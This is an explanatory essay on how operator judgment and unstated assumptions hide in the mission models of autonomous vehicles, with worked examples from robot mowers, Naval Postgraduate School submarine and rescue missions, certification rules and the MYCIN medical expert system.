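# Operator judgment and hidden assumptions in decision models of autonomous systems: finding, recording and certifying them

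## Mission models, operator judgment and certification

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person supervising each one. Robotaxis, survey submarines, delivery drones and crewless cargo ships all qualify to some degree. Engineers often describe such a machine's job with a *mission model*, which is a decision tree, state machine or rule list that fixes what the system does next in each situation the model distinguishes. A commander, safety assessor or regulator can read a mission model without reading the underlying software. But a trained pilot, driver or mariner doing the same job would use judgment at many points. The model's writer has to make these judgments in advance, pass them to someone else or leave them out, and the finished model seldom shows which.

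### Three ways to write down a mission

A robot lawn mower can illustrate the common forms of mission model. As a decision tree, its mission is a series of branching questions. The mower first checks whether it is raining, and if so, it stays in the dock. If not, it checks whether the lawn is clear. If the lawn isn't clear, the mower waits ten minutes and begins again. If the lawn is clear, it mows if its battery holds more than 30 percent of its charge and otherwise charges. Every run follows one path from the first question to an action.

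A finite-state machine describes the same mower by the states it can be in (docked, mowing, returning, stopped) and the events that move it between them. A low battery switches it from mowing to returning. If someone lifts it, it switches to stopped and stays there until someone presses the reset button. The state serves as a memory, so the same event can have different effects. For example, rain sends the mower home if it is mowing but has no effect if it is docked.

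A rule list is a ranked set of if–then statements, and the system follows the first one that applies. A robotic mower's list might be, in order, "if lifted, stop the blades", "if the battery is low or rain is falling, return", and "otherwise, mow". The order matters because an unconditional "mow" at the top would keep the mower out until its battery died.

A *condition* is a question asked at a branch, and its answer selects the next step. "Lawn clear?" is an example, and an underwater vehicle's mission might use "search successful?"

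Engineers like these forms because they are small and finite. The tree above has three conditions and four paths, and a tester can check all four in a morning. Engineers can also check such forms mathematically. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that once designers hold a drone's air rules in symbolic form, separate from its low-level control, they can verify that its decisions will be appropriate. Regulators get a fixed text that they can approve beforehand and consult after an accident. Driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision have no such text. Japan raised the matter in a UN working group in October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists the concerns as little visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility, and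 difficulty finding root causes after an accident. In practice, designers often combine the two approaches. A trained image classifier may well supply the answer to "lawn clear?" while the tree around it stays legible.

### When the judgment comes in

Before mowing, a gardener checks the grass for a hose, a toy, a hedgehog or a toddler. The mower's designer has to turn that check into something a machine can compute, such as "the camera detects no object taller than 10 centimeters". This condition is an *embedded judgment*, meaning a decision that needs skill or discretion but that the mission model presents as a settled condition, number or default. The 30 percent battery threshold is another, because somebody estimated how much charge the mower needs to get back uphill from the far corner on a three-year-old battery.

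Much of this judgment goes unnoticed because people exercise it without effort. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. The goal is only partly defined, and a human driver will "fill in" the details on the way. An autonomous vehicle has to decide those details without the driver's understanding of the surroundings.

People can also supply judgment while the system runs. Suppose the mower meets something it cannot classify, stops, and sends its owner a photograph, and the owner taps "continue". Stopping is the mower's *fallback*, which is what a system does when it cannot carry on. Other fallbacks include returning or asking a person. The tap is a small example of *remote assistance*, in which a distant person answers a vehicle's question or suggests a path without driving it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium,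 an industry group, makes the same distinction in its best practice for driverless cars, which describes guidance or suggestions "without direct control of the vehicle" (AVSC, 2023).

The two moments call for different evidence. A designer choosing a threshold has time, colleagues and data, but has never seen the particular lawn on that afternoon. The owner with the phone sees it, but only in one photograph and possibly in a hurry. A reviewer can examine the designer's choice before approval, but the owner's choice depends on someone being reachable, attentive and competent on the day. The diagram shows the same words, "lawn clear?", whoever answers. For more serious machines, the distant person may have to be a *qualified operator*, someone whose competence for the task an authority has formally tested or licensed.

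### The world, the requirements and the specification

Requirements engineers have a way of showing where such dependencies enter. It starts from a distinction between the world and the machine, which *Software and System Modeling Based on a Unified Formal Semantics* (2014) credits to the software researcher Michael Jackson. The problem lies in the world; the machine is the solution that engineers build; the two meet at an interface of sensors, motors and messages. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) restates the scheme that Jackson developed with Pamela Zave. Requirements (R) describe what people want to be true in the world. The specification (S) prescribes what the machine must do. Domain properties (D) describe how the world behaves regardless of the machine. The safety claim is then

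D, S ⊨ R

or, in words: if the domain properties hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirements follow.

In the mower example, with invented figures, the requirement is that turning blades never touch a person. The specification is that the blades stop within 1.5 seconds of the sensor detecting an object, and the sensor reaches 1 meter ahead. The mower moves at 0.5 meters per second and keeps rolling while the blades spin down. It takes 2 seconds to reach a chair 1 meter away, so the blades stop at least half a second before contact. But a toddler running towards the mower at 2 meters per second reaches it in 0.4 seconds, while the blades may still be turning, even though the mower meets its specification. The specification guarantees the requirement only if no one approaches the mower faster than about 0.17 meters per second (1 ÷ 1.5, less the mower's own 0.5), roughly an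 eighth of walking pace. If no document states this limit, it is a *hidden assumption*, meaning something that must be true for the mission model to be safe or adequate but that nobody has written down.

Engineers would need a statement of this sort however much they improved the blades, because the requirement is about a child, the specification is about a sensor and a motor, and only a claim about how children and lawns behave can connect them. Engineers cannot derive that claim from the software, but they can state it as an assumption, look for evidence and restrict the machine's use to places where the assumption is likely to hold. This restriction helps to set the *operating domain*, the conditions of place, weather, traffic and use for which an authority approves a system, such as a fenced garden with nobody in it.

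Some assumptions are facts about nature, and others are duties that someone has to carry out. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) notes that the literature is divided on how to treat them. Zave and Jackson count assumptions as descriptions of the domain, while Axel van Lamsweerde generally treats them as prescriptions for parts of the environment. In his example of a train door, the software keeps passengers safe only if the sensor and the actuator work correctly, and the engineers responsible for those components can be asked whether they will. The mower depends on both kinds of assumption. That hedgehogs are short is a fact about nature, but keeping the gate shut is a duty of the owner, who may not know about it.

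Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, breaks confidence in a system into four claims:

1. The requirements capture what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation meets the specification, given the assumptions.

Checking the last two claims means comparing documents with each other, and much of that can be done by formal proof. Checking the first two means comparing a document with somebody's intentions and with the world. DO-178C, the guidance on software for civil aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, and Rushby describes it as entirely focused on the third and fourth claims. A developer could meet all 71 while relying on a false assumption, unless other safety work on the aircraft caught it.

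Rushby counts a failure of any of the four as a fault, which puts a wrong belief about the world on the same footing as a programming error. In his simplified model the chance of failure on a given demand is

P(failure) = P(failure if faulty) × (1 − P(fault-free)).

If confidence that a system is fault-free is 0.9, and tests show that a faulty one would fail at most once in 100 demands, the probability of failure on a demand is at most 1 in 1,000. If doubts about the assumptions lower that confidence to 0.5, the limit rises to 1 in 200, even though the code is unchanged.

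All this usually goes in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

### Approving a machine and licensing a person

*Certification* is a finding by an authority that a system, person or organisation meets set requirements. Using the same word for an airliner and its captain obscures a large difference in what the authority relies on.

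A driving test lasts perhaps forty minutes. From a few junctions and a parking maneuver, the examiner infers how the candidate will drive for decades, including in snow, behind an ambulance, or next to a lorry shedding its load. That inference is reasonable because the candidate is an adult human with a general competence that nobody needs to test. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) lists some of what examiners take for granted in pilots. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can tell that a sound is bad without having heard it before, and does not want to die. System designers rely on the same general competence. They expect any trained operator to behave professionally, but according to the paper this expectation is "never spelled out in any system requirement".

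When software replaces the operator, the written requirements are as sparse as before, but the operator's judgment is no longer there to fill the gaps. Written requirements are least likely to rule out the things that obviously no operator would ever do. Even the parts of a licence that are tested don't transfer directly to software. Fisher and colleagues observe that a written exam works for people because their limited memory forces them to reason about the subject; software could store every answer and be unable to apply any. They propose recording what each human licence tests and what it assumes, then finding a separate way to check each item in the machine. A few items can be dropped because they concern human traits, such as ego, that an autopilot doesn't have.

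One advantage of approving a machine is that every copy of the software can receive the same correction after one accident, which is not true of drivers. An authority can also extend trust in stages, as Rushby's account of airliners shows. Flight tests might supply 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. Rushby argues that the authority initially needs confidence only for a small fleet over something like six months, and that each trouble-free period then supports confidence in the next. The argument depends on people reporting and investigating every incident, and it does not cover situations the fleet has yet to meet, where a human pilot would improvise.

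Regulators sometimes try to capture all of a human operator's competence in a single requirement. A draft of the new UN rules for automated driving set the required level of safety at that of a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator that the comparison is sound as a general concept but insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. That seems right, because the phrase describes competence that a licence assumes a driver has, but leaves open how to test for it.

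### Do standards still assume a human?

In 2020 and 2021 Fisher and colleagues reviewed standards for robots, cars, railways, aircraft and medical equipment. They found none that dealt with truly autonomous systems, apart from BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Where other standards touched on autonomy, Fisher and colleagues wrote, the assumption appeared to be either that a human operator would always be there to resolve conflicts quickly or that the system had no real ability to decide for itself in unanticipated situations.

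This is no longer generally true for road vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that accompanying amendments extend existing regulations to vehicles without traditional driver controls. One of the two legal instruments, UN Regulation 185, was still pending in early December. Under a United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

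These rules still involve a person who resolves conflicts, now remotely instead of from the driver's seat, and in late 2026 regulators were still working out what that person does. WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to "remote" functions in the draft and found a definition for only one, remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles had already defined a "remote intervention operator", who does not drive, according to a guide from the French transport directorate, DGITM (2024). In October 2026 Britain proposed sorting remote support into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. Its paper, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, also suggested possible new requirements for how a vehicle performs when expected remote support does not come.

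The rules for autonomous cargo ships make the assumption about human operators explicit. The International Maritime Organization adopted a code for these ships in May 2026. It is voluntary for now, with a mandatory version expected by July 2030. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) states that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. Crew aboard or ashore must be able to verify and override the system's decisions, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026).

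Aviation is moving in smaller steps. Unmanned Airspace reports that the first AI rule proposal from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covers AI that assists people or teams up with them. EASA has so far addressed operations where the human is remote or absent in a concept paper put out for comment. In the United States, a proposed rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight would drop the individual pilot certificate and make the operating company responsible for training, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Companies would still employ supervisors and flight coordinators, but the government would no longer test each one. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the regulator sent its final text for White House review in July 2026.

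### The order of work

The human contribution persists and the documents describe it poorly, so an assessor has to look for it. The assessor first reads the mission model to establish what it does on every path and what testing those paths can prove. The next step is to look for human judgment in the model's conditions, numbers and defaults, and in the people who respond to the machine's requests for input. The assessor then records each finding in an *assumption register*, a maintained list that gives every assumption an owner, its evidence, the consequence if it is false and a way to detect this. For the mower, one entry would be "no one enters the lawn during mowing", with the householder as owner.

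Only then can an authority sensibly decide whether its certificate should cover the machine alone, the people around it, or both. Fisher and colleagues' division of a system into reactions, rules and principles can help with that decision. After approval, each assumption that could fail in service needs a *monitor*, which is software or a procedure that checks during operation whether the assumption still holds. In the lawn example, a switch on the gate would be enough.

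## Reading a mission model: what testing every path proves

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, which has worked on robot submarines since the early 1990s, have published a mission model small enough to test completely by hand. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) presents the model in plain English, as a diagram and as code, so a reader can follow one mission from a commander's instruction to the machine's next step and see what the tests don't cover.

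### Eighteen ways through a search

The submarine goes to Area A and searches it. If the search succeeds, it takes a sample of the environment there. It then searches Area B, meets a second vehicle in Area C and travels to a recovery position. Each goal either succeeds or fails, and the orders specify what the submarine does next in each case.

| Goal | After success | After failure | Sequences from here |
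|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | 18 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Recovery | 10 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 8 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Recovery | Recovery | 4 |
| Recovery: reach the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission abort | 2 |

The last column counts the possible sequences from each goal onward, and it is easiest to fill in from the bottom. Recovery has 2 endings. The rendezvous can succeed or fail, and either result leads to recovery, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 sequences. The search of Area B doubles that to 8. Sampling has 10, because success leads to the Area B search and its 8 sequences, while failure leads straight to recovery and its 2. The Area A search leads to sampling if it succeeds and to the Area B search if it fails, so the whole mission has 10 + 8 = 18 complete sequences.

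The researchers test the orders by loading them into a short program on an ordinary computer. The program prints a command such as "Search Area A!" and the question "Search successful?", waits for a person to type yes or no, and then prints the command that follows from that answer. A tester who works through all 18 combinations of answers has seen everything this mission model can do.

Many of the 18 cases follow the same route, because nothing later depends on whether the Area B search or the rendezvous succeeds. The submarine has only three routes: through all the goals, home early after a failed sample, or past the sampling to Area B. In *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012) had tested an earlier version that had no question after those two goals. It had only 6 cases, two for each route, depending on the answer to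 "At base?"

### What the runs establish

Few programs can be checked as completely as this mission model. Reading all 18 runs shows that every sequence ends and that the submarine never tries to take a sample after a failed search of Area A. The same answers always produce the same goals in the same order.

The researchers came to value testing every path after working with less predictable software. Their first sea-going vehicle, Phoenix, worked out its missions in the 1990s by logical inference from rules and facts. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports that the team learned from Phoenix that nobody can, in general, prove such a mission correct. For its successor, Aries, they wrote missions as finite-state machines and tried every possible outcome, which proved that the programs did what the team intended.

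The method works only if the mission has no loops, or if the designer caps the repetitions or sets a time limit, because a vehicle that can repeat a step indefinitely has an unlimited number of sequences. Long missions are also a problem. A chain of 20 goals like the Area B search, where both results lead on to the next goal, has more than a million sequences. But the mission model has no memory beyond its current goal, so a tester can check the individual branches instead. There are 10 in the submarine's mission and 40 in the longer chain. If each branch leads to the right place, so does every sequence built from them.

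Reading whole sequences is still worthwhile, because a person can then judge whether the plan makes sense. When Brutzman and colleagues did this in 2012, they began to doubt their own orders. They asked why the submarine should go home after failing to get a sample in Area A when it could try Area B, and why it should carry on after getting a sample if that was the purpose. They wondered whether the original orders contained a mistake and concluded that only a higher authority could say. The same branch was still in the orders a year later. All 18 runs can match the orders even if the orders are wrong, because the tests check whether the program follows its instructions. They don't check the first of Rushby's four claims, that the requirements capture what the customer wants.

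The final message of each run has a similar weakness. The program prints "Mission succeeded" or "Mission failed" based only on the answer to the last question, "At base?". Nine of the 18 sequences therefore end in success, but the submarine achieves all its goals in only one of them. In five it gets no sample, and in one it fails at everything except getting home. In one test run that Brutzman and colleagues printed in 2013, the submarine searches Area A, fails to get its sample and returns, and the log reads "Mission succeeded". If a submarine completed every other task but missed the recovery position, the program would print "Mission failed".

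This convention is defensible, because a vehicle that doesn't come back may take its data with it, and the written orders refer only to going to the recovery position "to complete the mission". But the label can mislead someone who hasn't read the code. For example, a commander who totals a year's "successes" to decide whether the search software is good enough would actually be measuring how often the vehicle was recovered.

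### A mismatch between a constraint and its test log

In 2012 the researchers added ethical limits to the same mission. Before each goal, the program now displayed the question "Ethical execution possible?" and the tester typed an answer. Two written constraints specified what the submarine should do after a "no". If it could not search Area A ethically, it was to go to Goal 4, the rendezvous. If it could not carry out Goal 3, Goal 4 or Goal 5 (the return to base) ethically, it was to abort the mission.

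The printed log of the first test run violates the first constraint. After the tester answers "no" at Area A, the program's next command is "Search Area B!", which is Goal 3. Brutzman and colleagues reprinted this log in 2013 directly beneath the constraint it contradicts. But the code printed in 2012 branches to Goal 4, so the log must have come from a different version of the program.

The number of sequences is further evidence of this. Brutzman and colleagues report that they examined all 19 possible answer sequences and agreed that the program incorporated the constraints correctly. Counting backward again gives 3 endings for the return to base (unethical, arrived, not arrived), 4 for the rendezvous, 5 for the Area B search and 9 for the sampling. A successful search of Area A leads to the sampling and a failed one to the Area B search, which together give 14 endings. If an unethical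 search of Area A leads to the rendezvous, as the constraint requires, it adds 4 and the total is 18. If it leads to Area B, it adds 5 and the total is 19. So the three experts seem to have reviewed every path of a version that broke the rule they were checking. Perhaps somebody corrected the code afterwards and did not repeat the test.

No submarine went off course because of this error, and it would take a minute to fix, but it shows how much an exhaustive test relies on the person reading the results. The program generates every path, but somebody has to compare each one with the written order, and people who wrote the order are prone to see what they expect. A second program could have made the comparison if it had been given the constraint as a rule about which command must follow which answer. A version number on the log would also have helped.

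The code also contains a rule for Goal 2, the sampling task, which the written constraints don't mention. If the task is unethical, the program aborts the entire mission, whereas an ordinary failure to get a sample sends the submarine home. That may well be sensible, but it is a judgment embedded in the code, and an officer who approved only the written constraints would not have approved it. The orders also don't include any command after an abort. If returning to base is itself the unethical act, the mission model stops there without specifying what the submarine should do next.

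### Who answers "search successful?"

The researchers model their software on the command of a crewed submarine. The top level sets goals, like the captain. The middle level carries them out and reports back, like the officers on watch, and the lowest level works the rudders and engines, like the crew. The 18 runs test the top level, with a person at the keyboard standing in for the middle level.

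At sea, software and sensors have to take over that person's role. Brutzman and colleagues allow questions about constraints to be answered by a supervising human, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors. They require only that each question have a determinable yes-or-no answer. In 2012 the team wrote that they did not expect coded ethical judgments to be as good as a human's, and called for much more research. They also pointed out that any such code would sit at the middle level, leaving the mission orders unchanged. This is convenient for the engineers, but an officer could approve orders after watching a knowledgeable colleague answer the questions, and the same orders could then go to sea with a sonar supplying the answers.

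Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much can hide in one answer. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the object is in Area A, and that the sonar detects it 80 percent of the time when it is there. Suppose also that the sonar never reports an object that isn't there. The search finds nothing. Then

P(present | nothing found) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 1/6.

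Suppose there are 100 such searches, and the object is present in 50 of them. The sonar finds it in 40 of those and misses it in 10. It also finds nothing in the 50 searches where the object is absent. The object is therefore present in 10 of the 60 searches that find nothing.

The mission model records "no" and moves on to Area B. It has nowhere to store the remaining 1-in-6 chance that the search missed the object, and running the 18 sequences again will not reveal it. That chance also depends on facts outside the model. If intelligence had put the probability at 90 percent before the search, the object would still be there in 18 of every 28 searches that found nothing, or nearly two-thirds. A second pass that also found nothing would cut the original 1 in 6 to 1 in 26, provided the two passes miss independently. If the sonar missed the object because it lies under mud, a second pass may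 add almost no information.

A "yes" can also be wrong. If the object has a 1 percent chance of being in the area and the sonar raises a false alarm in 5 percent of empty areas, only about one "yes" in seven would be correct. After a "yes", the submarine would usually be trying to sample something other than the object.

The 80 percent is itself a choice. In the command language the school developed for its vehicles, a search goal includes a required probability of detection, which one of the team's examples sets to 0.8. That might be ample for a lost instrument but reckless for a mine in a shipping channel. The word "successful" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the vehicle found the object or that it covered the area as thoroughly as the planner required. A careful search of an empty area would be successful only in the second sense.

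The design does protect against some failures at the middle level. If a search routine crashes or runs past its time limit, the goal counts as a failure, and the orders already contain a branch for that. But if a working sonar misses the object, it returns a wrong answer on time and in the correct form, and the mission continues down a path that the testers have approved.

### Success, failure and exception

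In the 2013 version, breaking an ethical constraint counted as failing the goal. The log could therefore record that the submarine had not searched Area A, but not whether it was unable to or not allowed to, and both cases had to lead to the same next step. Brutzman and colleagues suggested a third outcome to separate them, which the team later adopted. Each goal can now end in success, failure or exception, where an exception means that a constraint has been broken or is about to be. In the 2020 report's example, a vehicle moves to its next phase after a successful launch, troubleshoots after a failed one, and holds and waits for instructions after an exception.

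The extra outcome makes the model easier to read but adds many more sequences to test. If five goals run in a row, each leading to the next whatever happens, there are 32 possible sequences with two outcomes per goal and 243 with three.

The team's simplest example of the new scheme is Sailor Overboard, in which a drone or small robot boat helps a ship's crew rescue someone from the water. Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, draw it in eight phases. The robot launches, heads for the sailor's best known position, searches if it doesn't know the position, tracks the sailor until the sailor is safe, and proceeds to its own recovery. The other three phases are endings: after a success the robot halts and prepares for pickup, after a final failure it halts and puts out a recovery beacon, and after an unexpected problem it halts and awaits orders. This improves on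 the submarine's bare "Mission failed" because each ending includes a fallback.

The ship is near enough for an operator to order the robot away if it gets in the rescuers' path, or to take manual control. By August 2020 the researchers had demonstrated the eight phases in an interactive simulation in which a person supplies the results. As with the submarine, the demonstration tested the order of the phases, but not whether a camera can pick out a head among waves or how a machine would determine that the sailor is "safe". An earlier diagram from 2019 has a box that reads "Human decision or automatic launch?", which suggests that the designers had not yet decided whether a person would start the mission.

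In the diagrams for the longer missions, if the planner defines no failure branch for a goal, the mission follows the success branch even when the goal fails. An assessor should look closely at this default. It is reasonable for a routine position report, since a robot tracking a lifeboat shouldn't give up because one message didn't get through. But if the goal is to identify an approaching boat, the robot would carry on as though it had identified the boat. The planner would catch this only by noticing a missing arrow, which is hard to do.

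Those longer missions also bring back loops. The lifeboat robot keeps tracking and reporting until conditions change, and a robot defending a merchant ship from pirates may repeat its warning steps several times. Brutzman and colleagues list ways to stop such loops in their 2020 report, including a maximum number of repetitions, a deadline and low power, but they leave how exactly to encode these limits in the command language to future work. Until a planner sets the limits, the claim to have tested every path in the small mission can't be extended to the larger ones.

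### Checking the orders by logic

Human reviewers can miss a wrong branch, as the 2012 log shows, so it makes sense for software to do some of the checking. The team uses an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, from which a program can draw conclusions. The Mission Execution Ontology covers missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and their features. Its rules require, for example, that a mission start with exactly one goal and that a goal have at most one successor for each outcome. A reasoning program can then report contradictions and goals that no path reaches. The ontology cannot express the ban on loops as a general rule, so separate software has to enforce it.

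The most useful rules for an assessor would be the two that match a mission to a vehicle. A vehicle may perform a mission only if it can accomplish every goal in it, and only if it can recognize every constraint on it. The team had difficulty expressing both rules in OWL 2, the web standard they were using, because of the word "every". (They had the same difficulty with a related rule about meeting all the requirements of a single goal.) They could easily write the converse, that if a vehicle can perform a mission, it can recognize all of the mission's constraints. So if a planner declared a submarine suitable, the software could infer that it can detect a ship 1,000 meters away. An assessor needs to reason in the other direction, from sonar tests to a conclusion about suitability.

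This gap is not fundamental, because a few lines of ordinary code could compare the mission's list of constraints with the vehicle's list of abilities. Somebody would still have to fill in the list of abilities. The ontology contains relationships that a person has declared and others that the software infers from them, but inference cannot reveal that the vehicle lacks a declared ability in murky water. In Rushby's terms, these checks compare documents with one another and do not test the assumptions about the world.

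### The hospital ship

The team's most demanding scenario depends on a false sensor reading. Enemy agents secretly board a hospital ship and attach devices that imitate a warship's electronic emissions. A swarm of armed robots guarding friendly vessels nearby detects the signals. In a 2020 report funded by the arms manufacturer Raytheon, Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders for the swarm.

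Under the simpler orders, a signal above a set threshold makes the robots move in and attack. They damage or sink the hospital ship, which the report calls a war crime. Under the other orders, the robots first try to classify the contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and a person must then confirm any counterattack. In the scenario, this person refuses, and the robots search for the intruders instead.

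This comparison was designed, including the ending of each version. It shows clearly that robots have no opportunity to discover the trick if their orders include no identification step. But it gives no evidence of how often the extra steps would work, because it includes no error rate for the classification and no trial of people under attack deciding whether to approve a response. The human step is labeled a "rapid-response" checkpoint in the diagram, and a hurried officer looking at the same false signals might approve the attack. Identification can also miss a real threat. The report cites the 2000 bombing of the USS Cole, in which the attackers' boat looked harmless.

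An earlier project page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, argued that telling friend from foe is much simpler at sea than on land. That is plausible in open water, where there are fewer objects to confuse, but less so in this scenario, which is set in port and has an opponent trying to cause confusion.

The project has continued since 2020. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2021) addresses repeatable mission evaluation and a strategy for the data that unmanned systems produce. The project's undated code repository page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, describes four standard missions and simulated playback of key scenarios but reports no sea trials of them.

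### The case for orders an officer can read

The researchers aim to keep a commander's judgment where someone can be held responsible for it, and do not claim to have replaced it. They argue that legal accountability requires predictable behavior, and that software which reasons from general principles to actions in a new situation cannot offer this. A short list of goals can, and a naval officer who doesn't program can read, rehearse and sign it. By the standard of the 2020 report, an officer should be able to say, "Yes, I understand and approve this human-robot mission". If the officer can't, the orders probably need rewriting.

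Brutzman and colleagues also want difficult decisions to go back to people. In an example from 2013, a robot is following an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine reserve that the robot is not supposed to enter. The robot would either abandon the mission and return to base or refer the decision to its commander, as the captain of a crewed submarine might. They therefore call the system semi-autonomous.

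This is a reasonable position, and the tests support much of it. An officer can take responsibility for a set of branches that are all visible on one page, and rehearsal brings out useful questions, such as the doubt about the sampling branch. Referring exceptions to people is less reliable under water, where a message may not get through. The lifeboat mission allows for this by letting commanders set instructions beforehand, but these instructions are also judgments made by someone who hasn't seen the situation.

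The approval also needs to extend below the top level. In 2012 Brutzman and colleagues proposed a chain of specialists, with one named person accountable for the code at each level, and in 2020 the team recommended a formal four-level process for qualifying the vehicles themselves. Under such a scheme, the senior officer would be accountable for the branches, and someone at a lower level for the sonar's 80 percent. The 2012 and 2013 papers describe only the senior officer's approval in detail.

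## Where judgment is hidden in a rule or a tree

Judgments in a mission model are hard to spot because they are written in the same form as factual checks. A position fix settles the submarine's question "at base?", but a sonar specialist could debate "search successful?" at length. The table below lists seven places where a reviewer can look for judgments, with examples from an invented drone that carries blood between two hospitals.

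| Place to look | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a condition | What exactly supplies the answer, and when would it be wrong? | "Landing pad clear?" means that a camera sees nobody on the pad. A nurse may be about to step onto it. |
| Situations with no branch | What could happen here that none of the answers covers? | The pad can be "clear" or "occupied", but there is no branch for a pad under snow. |
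| The order of questions | Would another order change the result, and did anyone choose this one? | The drone checks its battery before the wind, so it may turn back into a headwind too strong for its remaining charge. |
| The default or fallback | What does the system do without an answer, and where would that be dangerous? | If it loses radio contact, the drone lands at once. This is fine over a field but not over a motorway. |
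| The ranking of goals | Which goal gives way when two conflict, and who decided that? | To spare residents the noise, the drone takes a longer route, even with blood for an emergency. |
| The decision to start | Who decides that the mission should happen at all, and what do they check? | The tree begins at "take off". A dispatcher would first ask whether a van would do. |
| When to break a rule | When would a good operator break this rule, and could the system tell? | The drone may never leave its approved corridor, even if a rescue helicopter is flying down it. |

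The decision to start and the reasons for breaking a rule are the easiest to miss, because a diagram seldom has a box for either. The places also overlap. If a drone lands on a motorway, you could equally blame a bad fallback or a missing branch for busy roads. It doesn't matter much which row a finding goes under, as long as somebody raises it. Discovering that nobody decided on a behaviour also counts as a finding.

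### Rules without their reasons

The medical program MYCIN is an unusually well-documented case of judgment hidden in rules. Developed at Stanford in the 1970s, it questioned a doctor about a patient with a serious infection and then recommended antibiotics. William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in January 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that within months he had written an essay about why one of its simplest rules was so hard to understand.

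*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's full 1983 analysis, gives the rule as: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. MYCIN held only the age and the prohibition, but it could still give the right advice because the steps in between are the same for nearly every child. Doctors skip those steps too. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly didn't normally think through the steps.

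The missing steps matter when a case is unusual. Suppose a child has an infection that may be fatal and tetracycline is the drug that would treat it. A doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth will break it. MYCIN could not make that exception because nothing in the program recorded that the harm was mainly to the child's appearance.

MYCIN's rules also left out its strategy. One of them concerned alcoholism and had five clauses:

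1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions held, two kinds of bacteria became suspects. The order of the conditions mattered in MYCIN, though in logic it makes no difference when conditions are joined by "and". The program investigated the clauses one at a time from the top, questioning the doctor where necessary, so putting "meningitis" above "bacterial" made it establish the disease before its cause. When Clancey listed the order in which MYCIN settled its main questions, he found a sensible plan that ran from the general to the specific: whether there was an infection, which one, whether the laboratory cultures were contaminated, and eventually which bacteria to treat. No rule stated this plan, which the authors had built in through the order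 of the clauses.

The clause about age looks just like the medical clauses, but its purpose is to spare the doctor a needless question about whether a toddler drinks alcohol. It also contains the assumption that minors are not alcoholics, so the rule can never apply to a 16-year-old who is one.

Some of the order in MYCIN had no meaning. When several rules bore on the same question, the program tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A student who watched it ask about neurosurgery, then crowded housing, then alcohol might have looked for a reason for the sequence, but there was none. Someone reviewing a decision tree has the same difficulty, because a deliberate sequence looks identical to an accidental one and usually only the person who wrote the tree can tell which it is.

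These gaps caused trouble when anyone wanted to do more than run the rules. If a doctor typed "why?", MYCIN could only cite the rule it was working on and the question that rule would help to answer. Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from the same rules, and found that it could neither justify them nor explain the general approach. He and a colleague then reorganized the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy separate from the medical facts. This took many hours with the people who had written the rules, who had to work out what individual clauses were for. Some meanings had drifted. "Significant" had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, and nobody had needed to notice because the advice was still correct. Similarly, a weight of 0.4 on a suspected organism generally combined how likely it was with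 how much it mattered to consider it when choosing treatment, so a number that looked like a probability also contained a ranking of goals.

Rules are also hard to adapt to a changing world when the reasons for them aren't recorded. Clancey describes a form of meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. One year it turned up in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organism there. A doctor who knows how the disease spreads can make sense of this, but a rule that checks for recent travel to the valley would miss those patients.

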